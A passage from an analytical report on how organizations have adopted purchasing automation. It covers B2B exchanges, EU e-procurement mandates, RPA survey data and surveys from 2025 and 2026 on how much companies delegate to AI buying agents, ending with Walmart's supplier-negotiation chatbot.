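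Accounts of the study often add that fewer than 200 exchanges would remain after 2003, but that number was a projection. The early draft takes a figure of 180 from Forrester, which assumed each market would have room for only two or three open exchanges.

Day and colleagues explain the collapse by distinguishing breakthrough markets, which could not exist without a new technology, from re-formed markets, where the technology only makes an existing trade cheaper or easier. Online auctions between strangers, such as eBay's, were a breakthrough market. Most business exchanges were in re-formed markets, where they competed mainly with existing distributors, brokers and purchasing habits. Being the first exchange in a market therefore did not by itself win buyers away from their usual suppliers.

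According to the draft, industrial buyers had spent a decade cutting their number of suppliers, and they cared more about getting the right part on time than about the slightly lower price that many auction sites offered. In construction, a contractor could call a local distributor from a mobile phone and have materials on site the same day or the next morning, so ordering through a website offered little advantage.

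Suppliers had their own reason to stay away from the exchanges, which tried to charge them 2% to 5% of each sale. That was more than half of a typical distributor's net margin. A distributor with a 3.5% net margin keeps €350 of a €10,000 order, and a 2% fee would take €200 of that. Competition pushed some fees down to 0.25%, too little to keep an exchange running.

A simpler explanation is that investors' money ran out when share prices fell in 2000 and 2001. Both causes probably mattered, and Day and Fein themselves stress how many companies rushed to enter the market. But *What Drives Market Transactions in B2B Exchanges?* observes that most new marketplaces never attracted enough trade however long they stayed open, which suggests they lacked customers as well as cash. Day and Fein had also written most of their argument before the eight-industry count was complete, so they did not simply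 fit it to the result.

The number of surviving companies is only a rough measure of how many buyers used exchanges, because a few large survivors could have handled more trade than hundreds of small failures. Some companies also survived by ceasing to be open exchanges. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Neoforma, which began as an open market for medical products, turned to software that helped buyers and suppliers manage their existing relationships. Neoforma's change is a more promising precedent for buying agents, which can also work with a company's existing suppliers. An agent that keeps moving orders to the cheapest supplier each week may meet the same resistance as the auction sites.

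### When governments made it compulsory

Governments could order people to use an e-procurement system, which no exchange could do, but at first the European Union mostly just encouraged it. In 2005 ministers hoped that at least half of public procurement above the EU's threshold (the contract value at which its rules apply) would be electronic by 2010. The European Commission's *Green Paper on expanding the use of e-Procurement in the EU* (2010) put the share at under 5% of procurement by value, even in the leading countries apart from Portugal. The Commission's *A strategy for e-procurement* (2012) estimated 5% to 10% of procedures. By then, over 90% of government procurement in South Korea went through a single central platform.

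By then the technology worked, and the Commission attributed slow adoption to the cost of reorganizing internal systems, low awareness of the benefits and a widespread preference for waiting. Public buyers also worried about connecting the new systems to their existing software, much as Davila's respondents had a decade earlier.

Portugal made electronic procedures compulsory for most purchases, from the public notice to the award, from November 2009. The EU followed with directives in 2014. Countries could delay the full obligation until 18 October 2018, and most did, according to the law firm CMS. From that date, public bodies had to advertise, send and receive all procurement documents electronically, with some exceptions, such as bids that need special tools or devices (Jennings, 2018, *Electronic procurement*).

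*e-Procurement Uptake* (Buyse, Dewyngaert and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Commission, provides the best comparative figures, covering 2012 and 2013. Publishing notices online was already compulsory for larger contracts throughout the EU, and its measured share was about 100%. The rules on submitting bids online differed between countries, so bid submission is more useful for judging the effect of compulsion.

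| Place | Rule on electronic bids | Share in 2012 | Share in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Compulsory since 2009 | 100% | 100% |
| Malta | Compulsory since 2013 | No figure | 100% |
| Romania | Compulsory since 2010 | No figure | 32% |
| Lithuania | Compulsory for at least half of procurement by value | 75% | 90% |
| Estonia | Public bodies must accept them for at least half of planned spending | 15% | 45% |
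| Netherlands | Not compulsory | 20% | 40% |
| Sweden | Not compulsory | 80% | 80% |
| Belgium: Flanders | Public bodies must accept them | 66% | 80% |
| Belgium: Brussels | Not compulsory | 1% | 3% |
| Belgium: Wallonia | Not compulsory | 0.06% | 0.64% |

Belgium comes closest to an experiment. Flanders and Wallonia had similar tools, and Buyse and colleagues attribute the huge difference in adoption between them to a Flemish rule. The rule was fairly mild, since it only required public bodies to accept electronic bids. Brussels is arguably a better comparison for Flanders than Wallonia is, because its public bodies used the same federal platform as those in Flanders, while Wallonia had its own portal.

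The comparison is limited because Buyse and colleagues give no figure for Flanders before the rule, and because a government that imposes such a rule may also train its staff better or care more about the result. Wallonia's share grew more than tenfold in a year, though from almost nothing, so two years of data cannot show how long the voluntary regions would have taken to catch up.

Sweden and the Netherlands reached substantial shares without compulsion, although the Swedish figure is an estimate of how many public bodies used the function and the Dutch figure covers only those that chose the national platform. Romania had a compulsory system but reached only 32%. Its government aimed for 40% from 2010 and did not expect to reach 100% until 2018, so its requirement was weaker than Portugal's.

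The EU-wide average for electronic bids rose from 27% to 36% between 2012 and 2013, partly because Malta, Romania and the Czech Republic supplied figures only for 2013. Among the twelve countries with figures for both years, the average rose from 27% to about 33%. Countries with compulsory or partly compulsory systems were also more likely to report any data, so the reported average is probably too high.

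Making e-procurement mandatory seems to have greatly sped up adoption where public bodies had a working platform and governments enforced the rule. Portugal reached 100% adoption, excluding small contracts, within about three years of starting in 2009, while voluntary adoption elsewhere had fallen far short of the ministers' target. The effect of the EU-wide rule is less clear, because Buyse and colleagues' figures end five years before the 2018 deadline. The Commission's later evaluation found that going paperless had helped to simplify procedures, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission's evaluation of EU public procurement rules is mixed*, but this finding does not measure take-up.

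No equivalent authority could order all companies to use buying agents, though a chief executive could order a purchasing department to. Even the public mandates mostly covered moving documents. Only Estonia and Portugal required electronic evaluation of bids, the step closest to choosing a supplier. The Commission noted in 2010 that automated evaluation was difficult for complex purchases, and Portugal let public bodies evaluate some purchases partly by conventional means.

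## The adoption record of robotic process automation

Companies began to adopt robotic process automation (RPA) widely in the mid-2010s. Unlike EDI and e-procurement, it does not need suppliers to take part. An RPA robot is software that has its own user name and password and works in the programs a company already has, much as an employee would. RPA's history is therefore a useful guide to how quickly companies hand over office work when no trading partner has to agree first.

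### How a robot handles an invoice

Suppose the pump maker emails its invoice for two pumps as a PDF. At a set time, the robot logs in to the accounts mailbox, opens the attachment and turns the image into text. It picks out the order number, the quantity and the total. Then it logs in to the ERP system, types the order number into the search box, and reads the agreed price and the number of pumps received.

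The order is for two pumps at €1,840 each, so the total should be €3,680. If the invoice matches, the robot fills in the posting form and submits it. If the invoice is for €3,720 and the company allows a difference of at most €25, the robot puts it in a clerk's queue and opens the next invoice.

The ERP vendor SAP (2021) describes a gas company where software robots post invoices that five finance employees had been posting by hand. The robots read each PDF from a folder, extract the data, check it against the company's records and post it. When something is wrong, they notify an employee, who corrects the data. The invoices have no purchase orders, so the robots cannot run a three-way match.

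A robot like this works at the fourth of the five delegation levels, acting within limits, but people have written every rule it follows. A clerk who opens the €3,720 invoice may remember that the pump maker agreed by telephone to deliver early for an extra €40. The robot cannot take that into account unless somebody has written a rule for it.

### Why robots break

Many robots use the screen's layout to find buttons and fields. This method is easy for people who don't program, but The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break* warns that a robot may not find what it needs after the layout changes. SAP, which sells RPA software, also says in its guide *What is robotic process automation (RPA)?* that minor changes to an application can disrupt robots.

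An ERP update that moves the posting button can therefore stop the robot overnight. A new invoice template can cause a subtler failure. If the pump maker now prints its delivery number where the order number used to be, the robot will search for an order that doesn't exist and send every invoice to the clerk. The company then needs someone who can find what changed and repair the robot.

### Deloitte's surveys

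The longest series of adoption figures comes from Deloitte, a consultancy that also sells automation services. The main run of reports in the table starts with *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) and *The robots are waiting* (2018), followed by three reports titled *Automation with intelligence* (2019, 2020 and 2022). All the figures cover automation across whole organizations, not just in purchasing.

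| Survey | Respondents | Had started | Had more than 50 robots or automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 143 | 45% | 0% |
| 2017 | 424 | 53% | 3% |
| 2018 | 478 | 67% | 4% |
| 2019 | 523 | 58% | 8% |
| 2020 | 441 | 73% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 479 | 71% | 13% |

The 2016 figures come from the 2017 report. The 67% figure for 2018 comes from a press release, *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018), and the 13% figure for 2021–22 from a Consultancy.uk article, *Companies turn to automation to enable remote working* (2022). Deloitte's own report for 2021–22 says only that the number of organizations at scale had doubled since 2018, which would put the share nearer 8%.

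The 2020 report gives the 2019 starting share as 48%, which makes the rise in 2020 look like 25 points, and ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* repeated the figure. The 48% is probably a misprint. The groups in the 2019 report (38% piloting, 12% implementing and 8% at scale) add up to 58%, and Deloitte's press release for the 2020 report also gives 58%.

In these surveys, organizations counted as having started with RPA even if they had only investigated it or tested it with one to five robots. Such organizations made up 30 percentage points of the 53% that had started in 2017. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation* notes that RPA needs little or no programming knowledge, so a company could reach that stage easily.

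In 2017 Deloitte expected 72% of organizations to have started adopting robotic process automation (RPA) by 2020, counting the 53% that already had and the 19% that planned to within two years. The 2020 survey found 73%, one point above the forecast. Deloitte also predicted "near-universal adoption" within five years, but the share that had started was only 71% in 2021–22.

Even the successful forecast benefited from a looser definition. By 2020 Deloitte was asking about automation in general. Of the 320 organizations that had started automating, 78% were using RPA, or about 57% of the whole sample.

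Deloitte (2020) then forecast that 93% of businesses would use robotics in 2023, again by adding those that planned to adopt it to those already using it. In the next survey, 74% used RPA, slightly fewer than in the 2020 survey. Such a forecast is accurate only if nearly all the businesses planning to adopt do so and few current users stop.

### How fast did scaling go?

The share of organizations with more than 50 robots or automations grew from 4% in 2018 to 13% in 2020. The logistic formula gives a growth rate r of 0.64 a year if the ceiling is 100%, and 0.66 if it is 73%, the share of organizations that had started automating by 2020. At either rate, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take about seven years, compared with the 18 to 36 years estimated for electronic orders in American manufacturing.

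That estimate of about 0.65 is weak. Even with random samples, sampling error alone would leave r anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.9. Deloitte's samples weren't random. It invited organizations to take part, and a fifth of the executives in the 2020 survey were heads of automation, whose employers had presumably already started automating.

Deloitte also changed its unit of measurement, counting robots in 2018 and automations from 2019 on. One robot can run several automations, so a company with 20 robots that each ran three would have fallen short of the threshold in 2018 and passed it in 2019 without changing anything. The share of companies that had started automating fell from 67% to 58% in the same year. A different mix of respondents or a different question is a likelier explanation than so many companies giving up automation in twelve months.

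The next survey adds to the doubt, because the reported share of organizations at scale stayed at 13%, while a curve with r = 0.64 and a ceiling of 100% predicts 22% in 2021 and 35% in 2022. Measuring from 2018 to 2021–22 lowers r to between 0.32 and 0.43, which means the climb from 10% to 90% takes 10 to 14 years. Scaling may have stalled less abruptly than the flat share suggests, because the sample changed again, with respondents from the Americas rising from 21% in 2020 to 47% in the next survey.

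These figures also use a generous definition of scaling. Fifty automations could cover much of the office work in a medium-sized company but very little in a company with 100,000 employees. The surveys measure the share of firms, not the share of orders or invoices that robots handle.

### Why scaling lagged

In 2018, 32% of survey respondents named process fragmentation as the biggest barrier to scaling, nearly twice as many as named any other, and it ranked first in every later survey. Fragmentation means different parts of a company do the same job in different ways. One plant might enter freight as a separate line on the order, another might include it in the price, and a third might keep the agreed amount in a spreadsheet.

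Each variation may need its own robot, or at least its own rules, and the ones automated later are worth less. Suppose a robot costs €15,000 to build and saves €2 per invoice. It pays for itself in four and a half months at a plant with 20,000 invoices a year, but takes five years at a plant with 1,500. Deloitte describes the same pattern among its clients, who found huge numbers of tasks to automate but few worth the cost. The average benefit was around $50,000 per task.

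Respondents also blamed a lack of IT readiness. Departments such as finance often started RPA themselves, and IT staff worried that the robots would introduce risks into the company's main systems. In 2017 only 31% of organizations that had gone beyond a pilot described their IT department as supportive, while 72% said the same of top executives. The 31% comes from a small sample, ten of 32 organizations, but a year later the share was still only 57% of 81 organizations. IT delays could decide whether a robot was worthwhile. Deloitte had seen robots of medium complexity take from 4 to 24 weeks to put into service, and at 24 weeks they no longer paid off.

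Divided ownership makes repairs harder too. If the finance department owns the invoice robot and the IT department updates the ERP system, finance may not hear about an update until the robot stops, and IT may not know that the robot exists. In 2020 only 37% of organizations had suitable standards controlled by a central automation team. Organizations also have to decide who answers to the auditors for what a robot posts through its account in the ERP system.

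Deloitte did not offer maintenance as an answer in its question about barriers, so the surveys cannot show how much it mattered. A simple calculation suggests it could matter a good deal. If each robot breaks twice a year and each repair takes two days, five robots need 20 days of work a year, which somebody can fit in around another job. Fifty robots need 200 days, nearly a full-time post. A pilot therefore gives managers little idea of how much work it takes to keep robots running at scale.

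Many companies also had no figures to support expansion. In 2020, half of the organizations piloting automation had not estimated how long it would take to pay for itself. Among all organizations that had started automating and had an estimate, the average payback period rose from 13.4 months in 2020 to 17.1 months in 2021–22. Deloitte attributes the increase to larger investments. Another possible reason is that companies had already automated the easiest tasks.

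Employee resistance seems to have been a smaller problem. Only 17% of organizations piloting RPA in 2017 reported any, although resistance to change had become the third most common barrier by 2020.

### RPA in purchasing departments

In *Robotic Process Automation in purchasing and supply management*, Flechsig, Anslinger and Lasch (2022) studied 19 public and private organizations and concluded that RPA in purchasing was "still in its infancy". Some large companies had begun using it, though. In *How software robots can facilitate the procurement process*, Křenková, Rieser and Sato (2021) describe software robots in the purchasing work of Siemens, the German engineering group, in the Czech Republic.

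The best later figures come from The Hackett Group's *2025 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025). Hackett, a consultancy, asked procurement leaders in late 2024 about the technology in their departments. Of these departments, 19% used RPA on a large scale and another 31% were piloting it, while 54% used e-procurement software on a large scale. More than half of the respondents' companies had revenue above $5 billion, so the figures for smaller companies are probably lower.

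Roughly a decade after RPA began to spread, about a fifth of these mostly very large companies used it widely in purchasing. Respondents decided for themselves what "large-scale" meant, so Hackett's 19% and Deloitte's 13% are not directly comparable.

Hackett's figures for generative AI, which most buying agents run on, resemble the early figures for RPA. In late 2024, 53% of procurement departments had at least a pilot of generative AI, but only 4% used it on a large scale. Deloitte's figures for RPA in 2017 were 53% and 3%. The match is partly a coincidence, since the surveys asked different people different questions, but a forecaster who took the 53% as a sign of imminent large-scale use would repeat a mistake many people made with RPA.

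### From robots to agents

Organizations still run RPA programmes, but RPA has become one tool among several. Among organizations that had started automating, the share using low-code software, which lets employees without programming skills build small applications, rose from 24% in 2020 to 40% in 2021–22.

More recently, RPA suppliers have added AI agents to their products. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms let users set up agents in a special area and insert them as steps in an otherwise fixed process. These agents draft replies to customers' emails, summarize messages or pass them to the right employee. In the invoice example, an agent could read the pump maker's email about the extra €40 and suggest accepting the charge, while the robot still did the posting.

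Starting with agents could be even easier than starting with RPA was, because a company with an RPA licence may only need to switch on a new feature. The share of firms using agents could then rise very quickly without much change in who makes purchasing decisions.

Like RPA robots, AI agents don't need suppliers' consent, and they can handle some of the variation that robots could not. But a person still has to settle the rule when two plants disagree about who may approve a freight charge. The IT and ownership problems also remain, and may get worse, because checking a judgement about a supplier is harder than checking whether a robot copied a number correctly.

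Agents are also slower and more expensive to run than RPA robots on at least some routine tasks. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared an RPA robot and an AI agent that each fetched medical reports from the same laboratory's website. The software had to log in, find the right patient, and choose and download the right documents, much as it would to collect invoices from a supplier's portal. Both systems did this for 69 patients and repeated the work a week later.

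| | RPA robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to collect | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, so a newer model might well make fewer mistakes. The experiment also never made the robot work on a redesigned website, where the agent is supposed to have the advantage. The costs cover only computing, not the work of building and repairing each system.

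That omission matters most for small jobs. For the plant with 1,500 invoices a year, the agent's extra running cost of about 16 cents per document would total about $240 a year, far less than the €15,000 assumed for building a robot. Setting up an agent would also cost money, but a company could reuse much of the work at other plants. Agents may therefore be most useful for the many small tasks that RPA left to people. Errors would reduce the benefit, because somebody would have to find them. At the rates Schulz and colleagues measured, the agent would mishandle about 53 of the 1,500 invoices and the robot about 17.

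## What organizations say they have delegated

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, consultancies, software companies, publishers and the U.S. Census Bureau surveyed organizations about AI or AI agents. Their results vary widely. In one large survey, 5% of respondents were scaling agents in supply chain work, while in another, 73% of procurement executives said they had begun deploying them. Most of the difference comes from whom the sponsors asked, how they defined an agent, and whether they counted pilots.

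### Who asked, and what they sell

The Census Bureau is the only survey sponsor with nothing to sell. In November 2025 it added detailed questions on AI to a regular survey of American employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses, from roughly 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted.

The consultancies McKinsey and BCG earn fees by helping companies introduce AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's yearly survey, and BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* covers companies' purchases of software and other technology. The Hackett Group, another consultancy, repeated its procurement survey in late 2025 and reported the results in *2026 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025), in an edition licensed by JAGGAER, a seller of procurement software.

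Gartner, which sells research and advice, ran separate surveys of IT managers (Gartner, 2025), business buyers (Gartner, 2026) and procurement executives. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) describes the survey of procurement executives. PYMNTS, a payments news publisher that also sells advertising, released *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026).

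ORO Labs has the most direct interest in what organizations say they have delegated, since it sells software that takes in employees' purchase requests and guides them through the buying process. ORO Labs (2025) surveyed more than 200 executives, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the results on agents. ORO Labs and Fairmarkit, another procurement software company, also sponsored Ardent Partners' *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026).

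Companies that sell agents benefit when customers believe their competitors already have agents, and consultancies benefit when executives feel unprepared. These motives don't make a survey's figures false, but they may affect which questions the sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the press release.

| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Question | Delegation level implied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
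| Census Bureau (Bonney and colleagues) | From November 2025 to early 2026 | About 117,000 U.S. firms | Did the firm use AI in any business function in the past two weeks? | Any, including advise | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all job levels | How far does the organization use AI agents in each function? | Act after approval or higher, by its definition | 5% scaling in supply chain; 40% of large firms scaling somewhere |
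| The Hackett Group | Late 2025 | Procurement leaders, 63% at companies with revenue above $5 billion | How widely has procurement adopted agentic AI? | Act after approval or higher, by its definition | 13% large-scale, 43% pilot |
| ORO Labs | 2025 | Over 200 executives at companies with revenue above $500 million | Has the company begun deploying agents? | Not stated | 73% |
| Ardent Partners | 2026 | 311 procurement leaders | Does the company plan to deploy agentic AI within 24–36 months? | Not stated | 67–84% |
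| BCG | 2026 | Over 200 technology buyers and executives | In which mode do agents run? | From advise to act within limits | A "clear majority" keep a human in control |
| Gartner, procurement executives (Gibson) | March–April 2026 | 213 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Has the organization defined when AI may act alone? | Act within limits | 18% fully |
| Gartner, business buyers | August–September 2025 | 646 buyers | Did the buyer use AI in a recent purchase? | Mostly advise or prepare | 45% |
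| Gartner, IT application leaders | May–June 2025 | 360 managers | Is the organization considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight? | Act without case-by-case limits | 15% |
| PYMNTS | May 2026 | 60 technology executives at U.S. companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | What may agents do in company systems? | Advise | 85–100% allow look-up only; none allows full autonomy |

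### Whom the sponsors asked

The Census Bureau's 18% counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if only the largest of ten firms uses AI, and it employs 910 of their 1,000 workers, the firm share is 10% and the employment-weighted share is 91%. The weighted figure is probably the better guide to purchasing, because large firms do much of the buying.

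Both figures cover AI of any kind in any of 15 business functions. Firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues list sourcing among the least common functions, together with production and distribution. Fewer than 41% of the 18% therefore used AI for sourcing, which is less than about 7% of American firms, and the true share is probably much smaller. A firm would count even if a buyer had only asked a chatbot about pump makers.

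Even this low figure depends on a recent change of wording. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A manager whose buyers used AI to compare quotes could reasonably have answered no. The bureau now asks about any business function. EIG, an American policy research group, compared answers from before and after the change and found that the gap could be quite large, depending on the industry. A chart spanning that month would show a jump in adoption caused partly by the new wording.

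In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one function, about five times the share of firms reported by the Census Bureau. But McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Few American firms are close to that size.

Larger companies use agents more, and their use is also growing faster. Among the large companies in McKinsey's data, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while among smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. The Census Bureau found a similar split for AI in general. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms. Forecasters who study only large companies may therefore overestimate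 how fast agents will spread in the rest of the economy.

### From 5% to 73%

In McKinsey's survey, 5% of all respondents said their organizations are scaling agents in supply chain and inventory management. The questionnaire has no separate category for purchasing, so a respondent might have counted a buying agent under finance or not at all.

Large companies were about 1.4 times as likely as McKinsey's respondents overall to be scaling agents somewhere. If the same ratio holds in supply chain work, about 7% of large companies were scaling agents there. Hackett's 13% is higher still, which is unsurprising because it surveyed procurement leaders, most of whom worked for companies with revenue above $5 billion. These three numbers are fairly close, given how differently the two consultancies chose their respondents.

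Counting pilots raises the totals sharply. Another 43% of Hackett's procurement departments were piloting agentic AI, which brings its total from 13% to 56%. McKinsey's total also rises when experiments are included. Among its respondents at large companies, 27% reported no use of agents, so 73% had at least begun to experiment somewhere in the business. The ORO Labs figure, which counted companies that had "begun deploying" agents, happens to be the same.

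The remaining 17-point gap between Hackett and ORO Labs is harder to explain. Growth in adoption can't explain it, because ORO Labs published its results in September 2025 and Hackett did its research later that year. ORO Labs may have surveyed companies that were more interested in such software, or respondents may have thought "begun deploying" was an easier standard to meet than "pilot".

*AI Rising 2026*, the later survey that ORO Labs sponsored, reports that between 67% and 84% of organizations planned to deploy agentic AI within the next 24 to 36 months. This adds to the doubt, since it is odd that so many were still planning to deploy it a year later if nearly three-quarters of large companies had already begun in 2025. Some may have meant new uses or a wider rollout, but it is at least as likely that many of the 73% had started only in a very loose sense.

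Answers in Hackett's own study depended heavily on the wording of the question. When procurement leaders reported how widely they had adopted each technology, the figure for generative AI was 71%, counting pilots. When Hackett asked the same leaders to choose the one description that best fitted their department's progress with AI, only 43% chose a pilot or anything further along. Many apparently had a pilot running but saw their department as still exploring AI or writing a strategy.

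GEP's *Top 5% Supply Chain AI Initiatives Achieve Breakthrough Gains* (2026), from a procurement software company working with the University of Virginia's business school, found that about 5% of supply chain AI initiatives reach scale. GEP's figure is a share of projects, while McKinsey's 5% is a share of respondents, so the two aren't directly comparable. If every company ran ten projects and each had an independent 5% chance of reaching scale, about 40% of companies would have at least one project reach scale (1 - 0.95^10).

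### What the sponsors call an agent

Suppose the pump factory has software that reads the quotations and ranks them for the buyer. BCG would count it as an agent, because the lowest of its three modes is an agent that only recommends. McKinsey probably would not, because its definition requires a system that acts in the real world and is "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Hackett's definition covers autonomous agents that carry out tasks without step-by-step human input, so the software might qualify if it collected the quotations itself. Gartner's survey of IT managers was the strictest, asking about agents that need no human oversight.

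Respondents may not apply these definitions. McKinsey included its definition in the question, which helps, but a manager whose software supplier calls a chatbot an "agent" may still report using one. The surveys that asked about permission or approval are therefore more useful for judging delegation.

### Placing the answers on the delegation levels

Most reported use seems to be at the two lowest levels, advise and prepare. Gartner reported that 45% of business buyers had used AI in a recent purchase. That use belongs mainly at these levels, since the activities Gartner describes are searching, vetting suppliers and working out what to buy. Gartner was studying how buyers deal with sales staff, and it counted individual buyers, so the figure would include any employees who used AI without their employer's knowledge.

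Another Gartner (2026) survey, of 101 chief procurement officers, found that generative AI improved individual employees' output and quality, but that the gains were considerably smaller at team level. This is broadly consistent with people using AI as a personal assistant while approvals and handovers stay the same.

PYMNTS found the strictest limits. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms restricted agents to looking up information. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out tasks, and then only with human approval. If the 60 respondents were split evenly among the three industries, that 5% is one retailer.

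This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that 40% of large companies are scaling agents that act. Some of McKinsey's respondents may have counted tools that only retrieve information. PYMNTS covered only companies that trade in goods or build things. Its article sometimes describes the access firms give agents and sometimes the access they "would grant", so a few answers may reflect policy about agents the firm does not yet have. The sample is also small. If 4.9% of such companies allowed full autonomy, a random sample of 60 would still include none of them one time in twenty.

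The best evidence on agents that act after approval is BCG's study, in which a clear majority of companies kept a human in control. BCG's middle mode, in which the agent does the work and people approve significant decisions before they take effect, is close to this level. The most common objection to going further was a lack of trust in autonomous decisions, named by 71% of respondents. Security and intellectual property risks came next (66%), and 53% mentioned accountability for what an agent does.

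Only 18% of the 213 procurement executives Gartner surveyed said their organizations had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, the lowest share for any of the seven preparations Gartner asked about. The share of companies that let agents act within limits could be higher, because a company can set a €5,000 limit for one ordering agent without having rules for everything else. But the result suggests that few large companies could let agents act alone across purchasing.

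Hackett's figures for individual steps show a similar pattern. They cover only AI that departments have formally built into their work, not employees' private use of chatbots.

| Purchasing step | Already implemented | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Market intelligence and price comparison | 11% | 24% |
| Running sourcing events, such as requests for quotes | 13% | 10% |
| Autonomous negotiation | 4% | 12% |
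| Contract management | 16% | 33% |
| Purchase order processing | 15% | 10% |
| Paying suppliers | 12% | 5% |

Autonomous negotiation is the only step in the table clearly defined as software dealing directly with suppliers, and it is the least implemented. Hackett notes that companies usually use it with smaller suppliers that buyers don't have time for. In the other rows, the AI may only be summarizing a contract or flagging a doubtful invoice. For purchase orders, 96% of departments use or plan to use AI features in software they already have. That makes it easy to start, but the figure is weak evidence that the software decides anything.

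Order processing is only two points ahead of sourcing events, even though the clerical steps after the award involve less judgement. This may be because EDI, e-procurement software and RPA already do much of the routine work and leave less for AI to add.

At the top level, Gartner's 15% of IT managers includes those who were only considering agents without oversight, so the share that had deployed them must be smaller. The survey covered business software in general rather than purchasing specifically, and it dates from mid-2025, which is old for this technology. A year later, PYMNTS found no company at this level, though its sample was much smaller.

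### Signs of retreat

The sharpest recent drop in delegation to AI agents was in software rather than purchasing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers and panel members whether their organizations let AI agents put software changes into live use after automated tests, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among organizations that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing this fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

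The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for some low-risk cases with the 24% that were building towards allowing them within a year. Much of the fall could therefore be in plans, which are easier to change in a month than working systems. The two surveys also reached separate, self-selected groups. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This difference does not explain the whole fall, since the share also fell among decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. However, that group numbered only about 74 in August and included some whose organizations had no autonomous agents.

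Software changes are an imperfect guide to purchasing. A company can often undo a faulty update within minutes, whereas a supplier may hold it to a mistaken order. But a faulty update can reach every customer at once, unlike a mistaken order for two pumps. Another result from the August survey probably applies better to purchasing. Among organizations that test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous year. That gives procurement managers a reason to keep approving orders themselves.

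Within procurement, the signs of cooling are milder. In July 2025 Gartner (2025) placed generative AI for procurement in its "trough of disillusionment", the stage at which early projects disappoint and interest drops. It listed poor data, high and unpredictable costs and difficulty connecting to existing systems among the obstacles. In Hackett's figures, large-scale use of generative AI in procurement still rose from 4% in late 2024 to 12% a year later, and pilots also increased.

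Costs may slow some organizations. About one in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI agents, though most organizations still planned to spend more on AI. Announced plans, including the 67–84% in the Ardent Partners survey, may also overstate what organizations will do. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Although that question was about jobs rather than agents, respondents overestimated how quickly their own organizations would change.

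### Orders and money

All of these surveys measure firm share or something like it. None measures order share or spend share, and the results are consistent with a very wide range of values for both.

The 4% of companies in Hackett's survey that had implemented autonomous negotiation could have handed agents a small part of their negotiations or all of them. The surveyed companies spent a median of $2.9 billion a year with suppliers, and one that let an agent negotiate $29 million of small contracts, or 1% of that total, could correctly report that it had implemented autonomous negotiation. If every surveyed company spent the same amount and the 4% each handed over 1% of their spending, agents would negotiate 0.04% of the group's spending. If the 4% handed over every negotiation, the share would be 4%. Pilots would add a little to either figure.

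Asking suppliers would not solve this. The Census Bureau could measure electronic orders from sellers because a manufacturer knows how an order arrived, but the pump maker receives the same purchase order whether a buyer or an agent chose its pump. Companies' own order records would be better evidence because they often show whether a person or a software account entered each line, as the paint company's data did. But those records would not show that an agent had picked the supplier if a buyer then typed in the order.

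## Buying agents already at work

A well-described deployment can show what a company lets its buying agent commit to, while surveys show how many organizations say they have started using one. The best-documented agents negotiate with small suppliers, and the fullest account is of Walmart's.

### Walmart and its small suppliers

Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one. About a fifth had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, according to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a Harvard Business Review article by Remko Van Hoek, Michael DeWitt (then a Walmart executive) and two colleagues. In early 2021 Walmart tested a chatbot from the startup Pactum on 89 suppliers in Canada that sold things Walmart used itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

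Before a chatbot like this contacts any supplier, the customer's staff and Pactum's negotiation experts set targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, as Kahn (2021) explains in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*. They also decide how much of one term the customer would give up to gain another, and what limits the customer will not cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and looks for the deal that is worth most to the customer and still satisfactory to the supplier.

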